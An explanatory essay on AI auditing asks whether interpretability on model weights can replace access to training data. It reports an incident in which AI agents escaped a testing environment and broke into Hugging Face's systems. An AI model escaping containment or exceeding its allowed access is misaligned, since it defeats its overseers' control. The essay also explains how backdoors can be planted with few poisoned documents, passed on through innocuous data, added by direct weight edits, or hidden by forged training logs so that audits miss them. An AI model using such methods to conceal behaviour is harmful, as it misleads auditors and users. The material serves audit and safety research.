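# Whether interpretability on a model's weights can replace access to its training data in an audit

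## Training data, weights and the questions an audit asks

An AI audit is an examination of an AI model, and often of the company behind it, by people who did not build it. Auditors of language models want to know what a model can do, how it behaves when nobody is checking, and whether its developer's claims about it are true. Some of the best evidence is in the training data, the texts and tasks the model learned from, but outsiders rarely get to read it. For many models, however, anyone can download the weights, the very large file of numbers that training produces. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, have built tools for examining weights. Auditors may be able to use these tools to work out what the training data would have shown. Researchers still disagree about how often this works and what resources it takes, and are running experiments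 to find out.

### What training leaves behind

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and produces a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The weights are numbers learned in training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Together with the architecture (the plan of the layers and their connections), they determine how the model computes its outputs. The activations are the intermediate results for a particular input, so they change with every word the user types. According to *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the largest models have a trillion weights, which take up about two terabytes of disk.

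Developers set a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, they feed the model an enormous body of text and adjust the weights a little at each step so that it predicts the next word better. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as conversations in which an assistant answers questions helpfully. The version that a developer starts fine-tuning from is called the base model. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies tasks and a way of scoring attempts, the model produces the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The model has no fixed text to imitate at this stage, so "training data" has to include the tasks and any preference labels, which are people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

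In a hypothetical case, a bank fine-tunes a freely available base model on 20,000 customer conversations. In 200 of them, someone has arranged for the customer to mention owning a boat and for the assistant to recommend one insurer, Larkfield, whatever the customer asked. The resulting assistant recommends Larkfield to customers who mention owning a boat and otherwise behaves normally. This is a hidden behaviour, meaning one that training put into a model and that ordinary questioning does not reveal. It is also a backdoor, because it appears only on certain inputs. The trigger is the feature those inputs share, which here is the mention of a boat.

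An auditor who has the training conversations can search them for company names, find Larkfield in 200 of them, read a dozen and notice that they mention boats. The weights can't be searched this way because they are billions of numbers, not text. Training on the 200 conversations did change those numbers, which is why the assistant behaves as it does. But an auditor who has only the weights would have to send a message about a boat to see the behaviour in testing, and would have no reason to think of boats when testing a banking assistant.

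### Five questions

Auditors go to training data with different questions, and a method that helps with one may be useless for another. Five of them matter here:

1. Was this text or topic in the training set? (Did any conversation mention Larkfield?)
2. In what proportions did the developer mix different kinds of data? (One conversation in a hundred involved a boat.)
3. On what inputs does a hidden behaviour appear? (Messages that mention a boat.)
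4. Which examples caused a behaviour? (Those 200, and not some genuine insurance advice elsewhere in the set.)
5. Is it safe to say that training put in nothing of a given kind? (No other company gets the same treatment.)

Answering question 1 does not answer question 2, though the two look similar. Most research on question 1 concerns membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a particular text. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) point out in *WARP* that these tests assess texts one at a time and give no overall view of the training mixture. Combining the results gives an estimate that depends on which texts the auditor tested.

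Question 4 is about causes, so even an auditor with the complete dataset can only identify candidates until someone checks how the model would have turned out without them. Reading the data has other limits too, which makes it an imperfect standard to compare the weights against.

Question 5 is the hardest to answer with a method that works by finding things, because it requires showing that something is absent. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the bank's assistant has a second backdoor, and uses a method that finds such backdoors 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance of a second backdoor falls to about 2% (0.02 divided by 0.92). If the method detects only 30% of such backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 7%. So the value of a clean report depends on the method's detection rate, which has to be measured.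 Researchers do this by training known flaws into test models and counting how many the auditors find.

Weights replace training data for one of these questions when an auditor can use them to answer it about as reliably as with the data, using a feasible amount of time and resources. Discovering that the assistant favours Larkfield is useful, but it does not identify the conversations responsible, so it leaves question 4 open. Information that the weights contain does not count if extracting it would take more time or resources than any auditor has.

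There is some evidence that how well one audit resource can substitute for another depends on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated auditors with varying amounts of model access, queries and computing power, and found which combinations performed equally well. For estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access to the model. For catching a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another, access to the internals was decisive. Goyal and colleagues use "data" to mean queries put to the model, and they did not vary access to training data, so the trade-offs they measured do not carry over to it. Still, their results make it unlikely that a single yes or no will answer all five questions.

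### Four positions an auditor may be in

What an auditor can learn from a model's weights depends a good deal on what else is available for comparison.

With the weights alone, an auditor can run the model on any input, record its activations and fine-tune it further, but has nothing to compare it with. If the bank's assistant favors Larkfield, the auditor cannot tell whether this came from the bank's fine-tuning or from the base model.

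An auditor who has the base model as well as the weights can remove that doubt by comparing the two versions and studying only what changed. Openly released models commonly come with a public base model but without the data used to fine-tune it. Morris and colleagues give DeepSeek-R1 and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models as examples. The difference between the versions still combines all the effects of fine-tuning. In the bank's case, it reflects all 20,000 conversations, 99% of them innocent.

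A third auditor has the weights, the base model and some clean fine-tunes, which are other models that developers trained from the same base on ordinary data. Assistants from three other banks, for example, would also differ from the base model in their politeness and their knowledge of mortgages, but only the suspect assistant would differ on insurers. However, the auditor must either trust that the other models are clean or audit them as well.

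In the last position, the auditor has the weights and a sample of the data, which may come from the developer or be drawn by the auditor from the source the developer used. WARP, Huang and colleagues' method for estimating a training mixture, needs the base model and labelled examples from that same source, though not the examples the developer actually trained on. A sample is weak evidence about anything rare. If 1% of the bank's conversations include a boat, a random sample of 100 would include none about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). A developer with something to hide would also not choose the sample at random.

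None of these auditors has the logs or the versions that the developer saved during training, and that can matter. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in this conclusion because it is seeking work as an embedded evaluator. The point about timing holds regardless, and it applies to the final weights as much as to tests of the final model.

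### Why developers release weights and keep the data

General-purpose models increasingly reach the public without the recipes for their data, which Huang and colleagues call an "access asymmetry". *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) attributes this secrecy to competition, which has made companies more restrictive about both data and architecture, though Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek are partial exceptions. Developers that keep their weights private tend to disclose even less. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a scorecard on company disclosure, gives OpenAI zero for explaining how it acquires data. OpenAI's documentation for o3 and o4-mini had offered one sentence on the subject, which mentions public internet material, licensed or partner material, and material from users and human trainers.

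Developers most often cite trade secrets as their reason for withholding training data. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, accept that full disclosure could expose data selection and safety training methods that competitors could copy and attackers could exploit. Privacy is the next reason, since the data include what real people wrote. A searchable corpus would also show which copyrighted works a developer had used, which is a problem for any company that expects to be sued over them. Pretraining sets run to trillions of words, so even a willing developer would have to build a controlled way of searching them and find staff to supervise it. Charnock and colleagues discuss privacy-preserving tools that might let outsiders query a dataset without seeing all of it, but expect that these must first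 become more efficient on large computations.

### What outside auditors and regulators get

A developer who promises "white-box" access may or may not be offering the training data, because papers define the term differently. Charnock and colleagues use it for full access to a model's activations and gradients, with freedom to fine-tune, and grade disclosure of training data on a separate scale. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data as part of white-box access.

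The separate scale is more informative. At its lowest level, the developer names excluded topics and sources and the subjects that fine-tuning covered, so the answers to questions 1 and 5 rest on the developer's word. The middle level adds figures such as the share of the data with dangerous uses, which partly answer question 2. The evaluator can run controlled queries on the datasets only at the top level, and the lower levels would not have led anyone to the bank's boats.

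Audit practice at the start of 2026 was far below that top level. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that, as of December 2025, most evaluators could only send a model text and read its replies, as any customer can. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Access then widened over the year, but mostly to models and company practices. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR's summary of what it received does not mention training data. Each company could redact material about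 itself or withdraw without an announcement.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face break-in. Goyal and colleagues add that the investigation covered seven questions agreed in advance, and that the investigators could not query the main model involved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models and analyse the training data. This request suggests that investigators do not normally have such access.

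In September the leading companies promised evaluators what Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises as employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team such access. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), lists training information among the material too commercially sensitive to publish, and presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

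Employee-like access could include the training data, since some employees can read it. That will depend on contracts that few outsiders have seen. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, from October, reports that both companies worried that evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals, and had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. One of its sources said that what a laboratory considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. Training data is an obvious candidate for that overlap.

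Regulators in the European Union have legal powers to evaluate AI models, so they need not rely on developers' goodwill. The European Commission's *Article 92* page on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, allows evaluations of a general-purpose model to check compliance when the information already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The Commission may demand access through a programming interface, access to the source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs.

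Training data is not on that list. The list is open-ended, and the Commission may ask for every level of access that a provider's own employees have, so it could try to obtain the data that way. But the article concerns access to "the general-purpose AI model" and its elements, and a provider could argue that a dataset is not an element of the model. Until someone tests that argument, a Commission-appointed expert could lawfully obtain a model's weights and still have no clear right to search its training data.

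## What reading the training data shows an auditor, and what it misses

An auditor with complete access still has to find the relevant data. At two minutes each, the bank's 20,000 conversations would take one person about four months of full-time reading, and nobody could read a whole pretraining set. Auditors therefore search for what they already suspect, sort the rest into groups, have a language model read samples, and then try to connect a behaviour to particular examples.

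### Searching, sorting and sampling

Exact search finds every occurrence of a given string of characters. In the bank's data, a search for "boat" misses customers who mention a yacht or mooring fees instead. Semantic search can find these customers. A separate model converts each passage into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor embeds a query and retrieves the passages with the closest embeddings.

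*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, one of the few capable models whose data is public, for leaked questions from four benchmarks. The researchers embedded all the post-training data but only a random 1% of the pretraining mix. They retrieved the closest matches to each question and had a language model judge a sample of them, because passages can be close in meaning without being duplicates. Several puzzles from one benchmark appeared in the data word for word.

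An auditor who doesn't suspect anything specific has nothing to search for. Clustering is the usual way around this. Software groups similar examples, by embedding or by the features of a sparse autoencoder (a tool for breaking activations into nameable parts), and the auditor looks at what each group has in common. The bank's conversations would probably fall into groups such as mortgages, cards and lost passwords. The 200 boat owners might not form their own group, since they ask about all of these things.

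A language model can also read the examples one by one and flag, for example, any in which the assistant recommends a company that the customer didn't ask about. It can read every example in a fine-tuning set. What it flags depends on its instructions, though, and a model told to look for toxic answers may well pass over a polite recommendation of an insurer.

### Attributing a behaviour to examples

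Suppose the auditor has seen the assistant recommend Larkfield to a boat owner and wants to know which conversations caused it. The direct test is to remove one conversation, retrain and see what changes, but covering the whole set that way would take 20,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula as

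I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ\*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ\*, z)

where

- z is a training example and z′ is the output to be explained;
- θ\* stands for the trained weights;
- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text;
- ∇L is the gradient of the loss, a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly;
- H is the Hessian of the average training loss, a table of how the slope for each weight depends on every other weight, and H⁻¹ is its inverse;
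- ᵀ marks a transpose, which makes the whole product a single number.

The last term gives the direction in which z pushed the weights. Multiplying it by H⁻¹ estimates how the trained weights would shift if z counted for slightly less, and the first term converts that shift into a change in the loss on z′. A high positive score means the model would probably have been worse at producing z′ without z. The calculation uses both the weights and the data, so an auditor with only the data could not do it.

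A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries, which is far too large to compute or invert. The approximation that needs the least compute leaves the Hessian out and compares gradients directly. K-FAC, which is more faithful, handles the layers separately and assumes that the inputs to a layer are statistically independent of the gradients coming back to it. EK-FAC corrects the scale of the K-FAC result but keeps the same structure. These approximations lose information about how weights act together. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example from attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words affect the current one. Treating a head's two main weight matrices as separate blocks sets the interaction between them to zero, although training changes them in a strongly correlated way. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) fits its approximation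 only to selected layers of another type, so its curvature estimate leaves out attention weights entirely.

Even with an exact Hessian, the formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. It also considers one example at a time. If 200 conversations teach the same lesson, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so the formula can miss their combined effect.

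Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether training examples with high influence scores are related to the behaviour. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then retrained them without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact, to establish which sentences the influence scores should find. Up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring examples contained the right pattern when it was the one in "There are few cars". For reflexives ("The boy hurt himself"), the best figure for influence scores was 30%, compared with 100% for an ordinary keyword ranking. For facts, the best figure for influence scores was 35%. Many of the other high-scoring sentences were more loosely relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee".

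The experiment also suggests that a model's knowledge of a fact depends on more than the sentences that state it. Removing the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one, lowered accuracy on well-supported facts only from 18.8% to 15.1%. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from sentences the filter missed or from lucky guesses on the multiple-choice test.

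Results on larger models are not much better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which the documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30–55% of cases. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that repeating an EK-FAC computation with identical settings sometimes gave different results. Influence scores are useful for choosing which documents to investigate, but I would not treat them as proof that a document was responsible for what a model does.

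### A harmful habit in OLMo 2

Researchers have nevertheless used data access to find the cause of a fault that nobody had planted. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family. Its developer had trained it on 378,341 preference pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. Before this stage, the model almost never complied with harmful requests. Afterwards, it still refused them when they came alone, but it complied 7.63% of the time when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

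For each preference pair in a random sample, Xiao and Aranguri ran both answers through the model as it was before preference training and subtracted the average activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. This difference is the direction in which the pair pushes the model. They did the same for the old and new models' answers to a sample of real user prompts, then clustered prompts and pairs by how well the directions matched. One cluster, which they had not set out to find, linked harmful requests that the new model had started to obey with pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused.

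They then built a direction for the fault from 150 prompts, ranked the whole dataset by it, and retrained the model on altered data. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs cut harmful compliance to 2.86%, while removing 30,000 random pairs cut it only to 6.67%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the highest-ranked pairs cut it to 1.66%. The mislabelled pairs came from an automated process in which GPT-4o graded answers by 20 models.

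Xiao and Aranguri also tried a simpler method, in which a language model scored every answer for toxicity. Removing the 3,000 worst pairs by this score cut compliance to 3.48%, against 5.13% with their own ranking, which did better only for larger removals. An auditor who already knew what to look for could therefore have achieved most of the reduction by having a model read the data, but clustering revealed the problem in the first place.

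This is about as good as a data audit gets, but Xiao and Aranguri needed more than the data. They also needed the model from before preference training, and the code and computing power to retrain it. They chose OLMo because no other recent, competitive open model came with all of these materials. The fault also had a fairly concentrated source, which isn't always the case. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) cites a study that found the sources of sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users or agree with them) so spread out in a preference dataset that filtering them out would remove much of the data.

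### Rare documents

An attacker can plant a backdoor with very few documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish, so that a model trained on enough of them would produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

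The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the poison 0.00016% of the corpus. If ordinary documents were about the same length, the corpus had about 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 was poisoned. An auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 1.85 million.

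Researchers searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix for benchmark questions. A random 1% of this corpus would include two or three of the 250 poisoned documents on average, and about 8% of the time it would include none (0.99 to the power of 250). Even when it included some, the auditor would have to notice a few odd documents among 1.5 million. An exact search for the trigger would find all 250, but the auditor doesn't know the trigger. A filter for garbled text might catch these documents, but it would miss poisoned documents written in fluent text.

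The same team found that the absolute number of poisoned examples also matters most in fine-tuning, in tests with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples. Data access is much more useful for fine-tuning because a language model can read every example.

In its summary of these experiments, Anthropic restricts the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and in one experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened them. These limits don't affect the sampling arithmetic, which applies to anything that occurs 250 times in 155 million documents.

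### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data can pass on a trait even when every example looks innocent. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, say, cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then filtered out any explicit reference to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. The student became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. An auditor reading the student's training data would see only rows of numbers such as 845, 778, 982.

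The main condition for subliminal learning is that the teacher and student descend from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues argued mathematically that training a student on a teacher's outputs moves its weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's, provided that both began with the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that a teacher's preference for cats slightly shifts which numbers it produces, and that training on those numbers can pass on the preference only if the student's internals connect cats and numbers in the same way.

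In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how strict this condition is, using small Pythia models with 160 million weights each. They counted a run as a success if the student was more likely to name the teacher's animal than every control student was. They had trained the control students on numbers from a model without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs (percentage points) |
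|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, at least in models this small, but it is usually slight without one. There were exceptions, including a rise of 61 points in one pair that differed in both initial weights and training corpus. In a second family of small models, the gap was narrower, with a median rise of 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 for models that differed in both.

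The condition gives an auditor little reassurance, because a developer who trains a new model on another model's outputs will often use one of its own models as the teacher, possibly one built from the same base. Tang and colleagues also tried training in which the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for each next token. The student again picked up the teacher's preference, even though the researchers had screened the text for the animal and related words. An auditor who received those texts would see the student's own ordinary writing but not the teacher's probabilities, which transmitted the preference.

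The data sometimes carry a little information about the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often each number came up, and the students still picked up 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia and 5–36% in the other model family. An auditor could therefore compare the frequencies with those from an unbiased model and see that something was off, though not that it concerned cats. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), other researchers have recovered a teacher's trait from such data by searching for a prompt that would explain the data. The same paper identifies the trait from the change in the student's weights, without using the data, so an auditor with the weights and the base model could learn something that reading the data would not show.

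It is also hard to know what to test for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to express a related trait as well as, or instead of, the teacher's own.

### What reinforcement learning leaves behind

Reinforcement learning records consist of tasks, reward scores and logs of the model's attempts. The tasks can be ordinary, and training can produce a behaviour that no document describes or recommends.

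OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless example through such records. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. When the habit grew worse in a later model, OpenAI's staff noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". They then compared training attempts that contained creature words with attempts at the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the attempts that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

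The habit had also spread to replies without the Nerdy setting. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 then found many examples containing "goblin", and OpenAI suggests that outputs from reinforcement learning had been reused in training as examples to imitate. A word search would have found those examples, but staff needed reward scores, usage data, and measurements taken over the course of training to identify the reward behind them. OpenAI did not report training a model without the reward to confirm the explanation, so the evidence, though coherent, is correlational.

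Automated attribution does worse on this kind of record. Nautiyal used reinforcement learning to strengthen a 1.5-billion-weight model's planted habit of answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". After a warm-up on ten examples, Nautiyal gave a bonus reward to certain early attempts that contained "QZXBT". In closely matched earlier runs, removing the boosted attempts and retraining had made the habit 15 to 35 percentage points less frequent, while removing the same number of random attempts had changed nothing. Nautiyal therefore knew which records had strengthened the habit.

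Gradient-based methods similar to influence functions picked out the right training steps more than four times as often as chance. But ranking the steps by gradient size alone, without reference to QZXBT, worked about as well. At the level of individual attempts, one of the main methods scored between 0.45 and 0.63 in five trials, where 0.5 is chance, and repeating the trial on the same model could reverse the result. This is one researcher's test of one artificial habit in a small model, so better methods may still do well.

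Nautiyal's training logs contained hashes, short fingerprints that can confirm whether two texts match but can't be turned back into text. To study individual attempts, Nautiyal had to generate new ones from a saved version of the model. A developer could hand over complete logs of this kind in good faith, and an auditor would still be unable to read the original attempts.

### Which questions the data can settle

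Data access is most useful for the first two audit questions, and interpretability would have to work very well to match it there. An auditor who can search the whole corpus can establish whether it contains a particular text, and can come close to establishing whether it covers a particular topic. The auditor can also count how much of each kind of data the corpus contains, but to get the proportions used in training, they need to know how often each source was repeated.

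The training data are a good guide to the inputs that set off a hidden behaviour only when the examples show the trigger and the behaviour in readable form, as the bank's conversations do. Finding the examples that caused a behaviour is harder, and confirming them in OLMo 2 took retraining. An auditor trying to show that training did not teach a model something can rule out a particular phrase, but not every text that might teach the same thing, and certainly not a preference passed on through number sequences.

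All of this assumes that the behaviour came from the training data. Someone with access to the weights file can change the weights directly, and researchers have developed ways to alter a single association in a model by editing a few of its layers. An employee at the bank could in principle use such an edit to make the assistant favour Larkfield without adding any conversations to the training data. An auditor could then read all 20,000 conversations, correctly find nothing wrong with them, and approve a model that still recommends Larkfield to boat owners.

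## How much the weights keep, and how much can be recovered in feasible time

The bank employee's edit changes the weights but not the training data. Anything that changes what the model computes must change the weights, so they are a more complete record of its behaviour than the training data are. They are a much poorer record of the data, because training compresses an enormous amount of text into a comparatively small file, and other texts could have produced much the same file. Information is recoverable in principle if the weights contain it at all, and feasibly recoverable if an auditor with realistic computing power, tools and time can extract it.

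### What the weights settle

The weights and architecture determine the model's output for every input, so an auditor with unlimited time could recover every fact about its behaviour by running every message a customer might type and reading the replies. These facts include which insurer the bank's assistant recommends, to whom and how often. The weights only partly determine behaviour that also depends on something outside the model, such as a service the assistant consults before it answers.

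Unlimited time is a lot to ask for, though. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a small model that answers questions about capital cities correctly unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with whatever answer the user has suggested. The model reads that phrase as four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, so there are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible phrases of the same length. At a million phrases a second, trying them all would take about 185,000 years. (Khilar has a far cheaper method, which compares the weights with those of the base model.)

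The bank's trigger is easier to hit, because many different messages mention a boat. If one message in a hundred mentions one, a thousand ordinary messages will set off the backdoor about ten times. The auditor would then have to notice that ten polite recommendations of an insurer were out of place.

### Many datasets, one model

A toy example shows how a model's weights can fail to determine its training data. Suppose a model has a single weight, and training sets it to the value that predicts a list of numbers with the smallest squared error, which is their average. Training on 2 and 4 gives a weight of 3, and so does training on 1 and 5, so nobody can tell from the weight alone which pair was used.

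Large networks also learn from averages. At each step the developer takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss for each one, and moves the weights by the average:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (η/b) [∇L(wₜ, x₁) + ∇L(wₜ, x₂) + …]

Here wₜ is the weights at step t, η is the step size, b is the number of examples in the batch, and x₁, x₂, … are the examples. Only the average gradient affects the weights, so two batches with the same average gradient produce the same wₜ₊₁ from wₜ, even if their examples differ.

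*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a way of faking a training record. The paper is about machine unlearning, which means making a model forget someone's data on request. A developer who doesn't want to retrain can find each batch in the training log that contained the unwanted example and look for a replacement with nearly the same average gradient. The edited log then leads to the same model but doesn't contain the example. The paper concludes that nobody can prove from the final weights that a model did not learn from a given example, and that even a complete log of training steps is not formal proof. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) applies the same method to disputes over whether a text was in the training set.

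Later work suggests that good replacements are rare. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, considered the set of possible examples whose gradient lies within a small distance ε of the original's. They proved, under fairly mild conditions, that the volume of this set shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 100, requiring a match ten times closer makes the bound 10⁵⁰ times smaller. Someone faking a log would therefore need very unusual examples, which statistical tests might detect. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that existing attacks don't reproduce the gradients closely enough to fool a verifier.

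These replies help a verifier who has the log and can recompute each step, but they do little for an auditor who has only the final weights. Dixit and colleagues ask how many examples could fill one gap when the rest of the data and the whole course of training are fixed, but this auditor knows neither. A developer also wouldn't need an exact match to mislead the auditor, who can't know what weights an honest run would have produced.

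*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) examines attempts to reconstruct training data from the weights of small networks that sort inputs into two classes. When such a network has trained for long enough under the right conditions, its weights equal a weighted sum of gradients from the training examples nearest the boundary between the classes. An earlier attack searches for examples whose weighted gradients add up to the observed weights, and it has recovered recognisable training images.

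Refael and colleagues proved that the search has infinitely many equally good answers. Within a region where the same units of the network are active, an example's gradient changes linearly as the example moves. The searcher can therefore replace one example with two others on either side of it without changing the sum of the gradients. If the training examples don't cover every dimension of the input space, the replacements can be arbitrarily far from the real data. The attack had worked because its users started the search from a good guess about what the data looked like. In experiments with synthetic data and small photographs, weaker guesses led to reconstructions further from the real data.

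The proof covers two-layer classifiers, not language models. An auditor of a language model also has a strong prior, because the training data were mostly readable text. This prior rules out many false reconstructions of the data, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two readable ones, such as 200 conversations about boats and 200 slightly different conversations about boats.

The auditor can't safely infer the training data from a model's behaviour either, because a model can produce something its developer never gave it. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes an image generator that drew a recognisable SpongeBob although its training set of openly licensed pictures contained no images of him. A model's preference for cats may come from texts about cats or, as in the subliminal learning experiments, from rows of numbers.

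### One bit per page

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the most data a model can hold in its weights by training small models on random tokens. Random text has no grammar or facts to learn, so a model that predicts it better than chance must have memorised it.

Each of their sequences had 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Writing one down takes 704 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With a trained model that gives the sequence probability p, writing it down takes −log₂ p bits, and the saving is what the model has memorised. If p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the sequence takes 100 bits and the model has memorised the other 604.

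As Morris and Sitawarin's team added training sequences, the total information their models stored grew until it hit a ceiling, which rose in proportion to the number of weights. The ceiling averaged 3.51 bits per weight when the team trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the file size raised it by only about 9%. Their overall estimate is about 3.6 bits per weight.

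They mention a model with 8 billion weights whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, its capacity is

8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 = 2.88 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about 3.6 gigabytes.

Spread evenly over the corpus, the model's capacity comes to 0.0019 bits per token, or one bit for every 520 tokens, which is about a page of text. At a typical four bytes per token, the corpus takes up 60 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times the model's capacity. The paper puts the corpus at about 7 terabytes, which is less than half a byte per token and too little for uncompressed text. Even at that size, the corpus would be more than 1,900 times the model's capacity.

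Estimates of how much a model can store per weight vary. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) contrasts the figure of 3.6 bits per weight with an estimate of about 2 from experiments on invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds only about 0.8 for another family of small Transformers. Morris and colleagues regard their figure of 3.6 as a lower bound, since better training might store more. They measured it on models with no more than 20 million weights, so applying it to a model with 8 billion is a long extrapolation.

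None of this affects the conclusion much, because the size of the file limits how much of the corpus it can hold. At 16 bits per weight, the file can store at most one bit for every 117 tokens of this corpus, even if the model used all of it to store training text and none for grammar. No method can therefore recover most of the corpus from the weights.

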